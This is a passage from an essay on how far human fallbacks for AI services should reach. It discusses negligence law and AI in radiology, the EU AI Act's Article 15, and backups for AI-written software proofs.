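Even with these problems, a limit on harm is the best starting point because it identifies the cases that need a fallback. Human-level performance is a reasonable standard for those cases if it is good enough to help the patient. The fallback's share of automated performance is more useful as a warning than as a rule. If that share falls from 22% to 2.2%, the operator should check whether the number of urgent cases has grown too.

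### How ordinary human care could become negligent

Courts may set the minimum acceptable standard before regulators do. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue that American negligence law will require doctors to use diagnostic AI once it is demonstrably better than they are.

A doctor has to show the care and skill of a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty, and what is reasonable changes with technology. In the *T.J. Hooper* case, a court held that a tugboat at sea in 1928 should have had a working radio to receive storm warnings, even though carrying one was not yet the custom. A later case produced a formula for such decisions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

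B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the harm.

American courts used to let doctors defend themselves by showing that they had followed custom, but more and more states have abandoned this rule. The law can also change quickly, as it did when courts required doctors to X-ray suspected fractures soon after the technology appeared. Froomkin and colleagues expect diagnostic AI to spread easily because a hospital can send its images to a computer elsewhere, which keeps the burden of adopting it low. A hospital that failed to use the AI "without a good excuse" would then risk liability for a wrong diagnosis, even if the same care would have met the standard a few years earlier.

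This is convincing for a hospital that could use the AI and chooses not to. In an outage the doctor has no choice, but the hospital chose its backup beforehand, and the same formula applies to that choice. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an outage that would do $500,000 of harm, so P × L is $50,000. If a standby contract with a second AI supplier would prevent the harm for $20,000 a year, a hospital without one may be negligent. Five more radiologists would cost $2 million a year, based on the 2015 median salary of about $400,000 given by Froomkin and colleagues, and the hospital would not have to hire them under the formula. Apart from the salary, these figures are invented, but they suggest that negligence law could lead hospitals to choose a second machine over a human reserve.

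Froomkin and colleagues want to keep doctors involved, mainly because they fear that if AI replaces doctors, later systems will learn mostly from diagnoses that AI made, and nobody will notice the mistakes. Outages are not their main concern. They would have the law require both an AI and a doctor who meaningfully reviews its work. This would keep doctors in practice, though they admit it would be expensive. But it would not protect doctors legally during an outage, because a doctor working alone would not meet the requirement to use an AI.

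Froomkin and colleagues also suggest taxing medical AI to pay for a small corps of expert radiologists, who would check the AI's accuracy and respond to medical emergencies. This is similar to the reserve of critical workers that Price proposes for the United States. Froomkin and colleagues warn that it would be hard to decide how large the corps should be, since there would be few market signals.

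### Whether an outage is an excuse

Berz, writing about English law, argues that doctors should have a duty to use an AI tool only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE (which issues guidance to the National Health Service in England) has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information to judge when to trust it. Better average performance is not enough, because an AI that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular specialist, and it may do worse for types of patients that are rare in its training data.

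Once a tool meets those conditions, Berz expects doctors to use it by default and to explain themselves if they don't. The first explanation on Berz's list is "Was the tool unavailable?" This is close to an emergency exception, and it is a fair explanation for the doctor on duty to give, but it leaves open whether the hospital should have arranged a backup.

The American Law Institute, whose legal summaries courts often cite, took a similar position in May 2024 when it approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. According to Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025), the restatement compares a doctor with competent providers "in the same or similar circumstances". These include the treatment options available at the time and the resources available in that location or practice setting. A court could therefore compare a radiologist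 whose AI is unavailable with others working without AI. This is an inference, since the listed circumstances don't mention outages and no court had published an opinion on the new standard as of March 2025.

Hospitals can't rely on avoiding liability just because other hospitals are equally unprepared. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* notes that juries may sometimes override customary practice if it falls short of contemporary standards. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's highest court found that an eye doctor should have tested a 32-year-old woman for glaucoma. The profession did not routinely test people under 40, whose risk was one in 25,000, but the test was cheap. The restatement treats the case as an anomaly, so similar verdicts should be rare, but a hospital without a cheap backup could face one even if no other hospital had bought one.

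The standard will probably not change everywhere at once. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, expects the shift to depend on the specialty, the type of technology and how quickly doctors adopt it, according to Medical Economics' *Defining AI liability* (2025). Simon also raises the problem of doctors' unequal access to the tools. A hospital in an outage is in much the same position as one that never had the AI, except that the second hospital presumably has enough radiologists to read its scans.

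### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions backups but sets no minimum for them. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate and robust, and allows developers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. The article covers the AI system rather than the service that relies on it. A supplier could presumably comply with a system that shuts down safely, even if a hospital using it then had nobody to read scans.

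Shelby reports that a provisional agreement of May 2026 also postponed the Act's main high-risk duties, including this requirement, to December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The agreement still needed formal adoption when Shelby wrote in July. Medical devices count as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them, as Berz explains, so the later date would apply to much diagnostic AI. Like the CAA's recommendation R13 on airspace capacity, Article 15 is a reason to consider the fallback but does not set a minimum for it.

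### Work with no human floor

In some kinds of work, a machine could provide a service at a scale people have never approached. Suppose an AI model writes machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 100 software libraries, such as a proof that a library can't crash with a memory error. Verifying one operating-system core, seL4, took about 20 person-years.

At that rate, 100 libraries would take 2,000 person-years. That estimate is probably far too high, because a proof about a library could cover much less than the seL4 proof did. But even at one person-year per library, a team of ten would need ten years. People could not keep such proofs up to date by hand, so the human floor for this work would be close to zero.

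A minimum set at a fixed human level would require almost nothing of the fallback, and people could not deliver any useful share of the automated performance. A limit on harm still works, because an outage would do little damage at first. Existing proofs remain valid when the AI goes offline, and an ordinary program can recheck them. This protection shrinks as programmers change the libraries, because the new versions need new proofs.

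Users can limit demand by staying on the last proved version and postponing new features. An urgent security fix can't wait, so programmers would have to release it after ordinary testing and review, as they do with most software today. This is tolerable if users still have the protections they used before the proofs existed, such as isolating a library so that a crash can't spread. If they removed those protections because the proofs seemed to make them unnecessary, going back to ordinary testing would leave them less safe than they were before the AI arrived.

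A second AI model is a better backup for writing proofs than for medicine. Two models with the same weakness may both fail to find a proof, but the checking program will reject wrong proofs, so their shared mistakes mostly cause delay. People still have to check that each proof covers the right property. This is much less work than writing the proofs, and a few experts who practised it could keep doing it during an outage.
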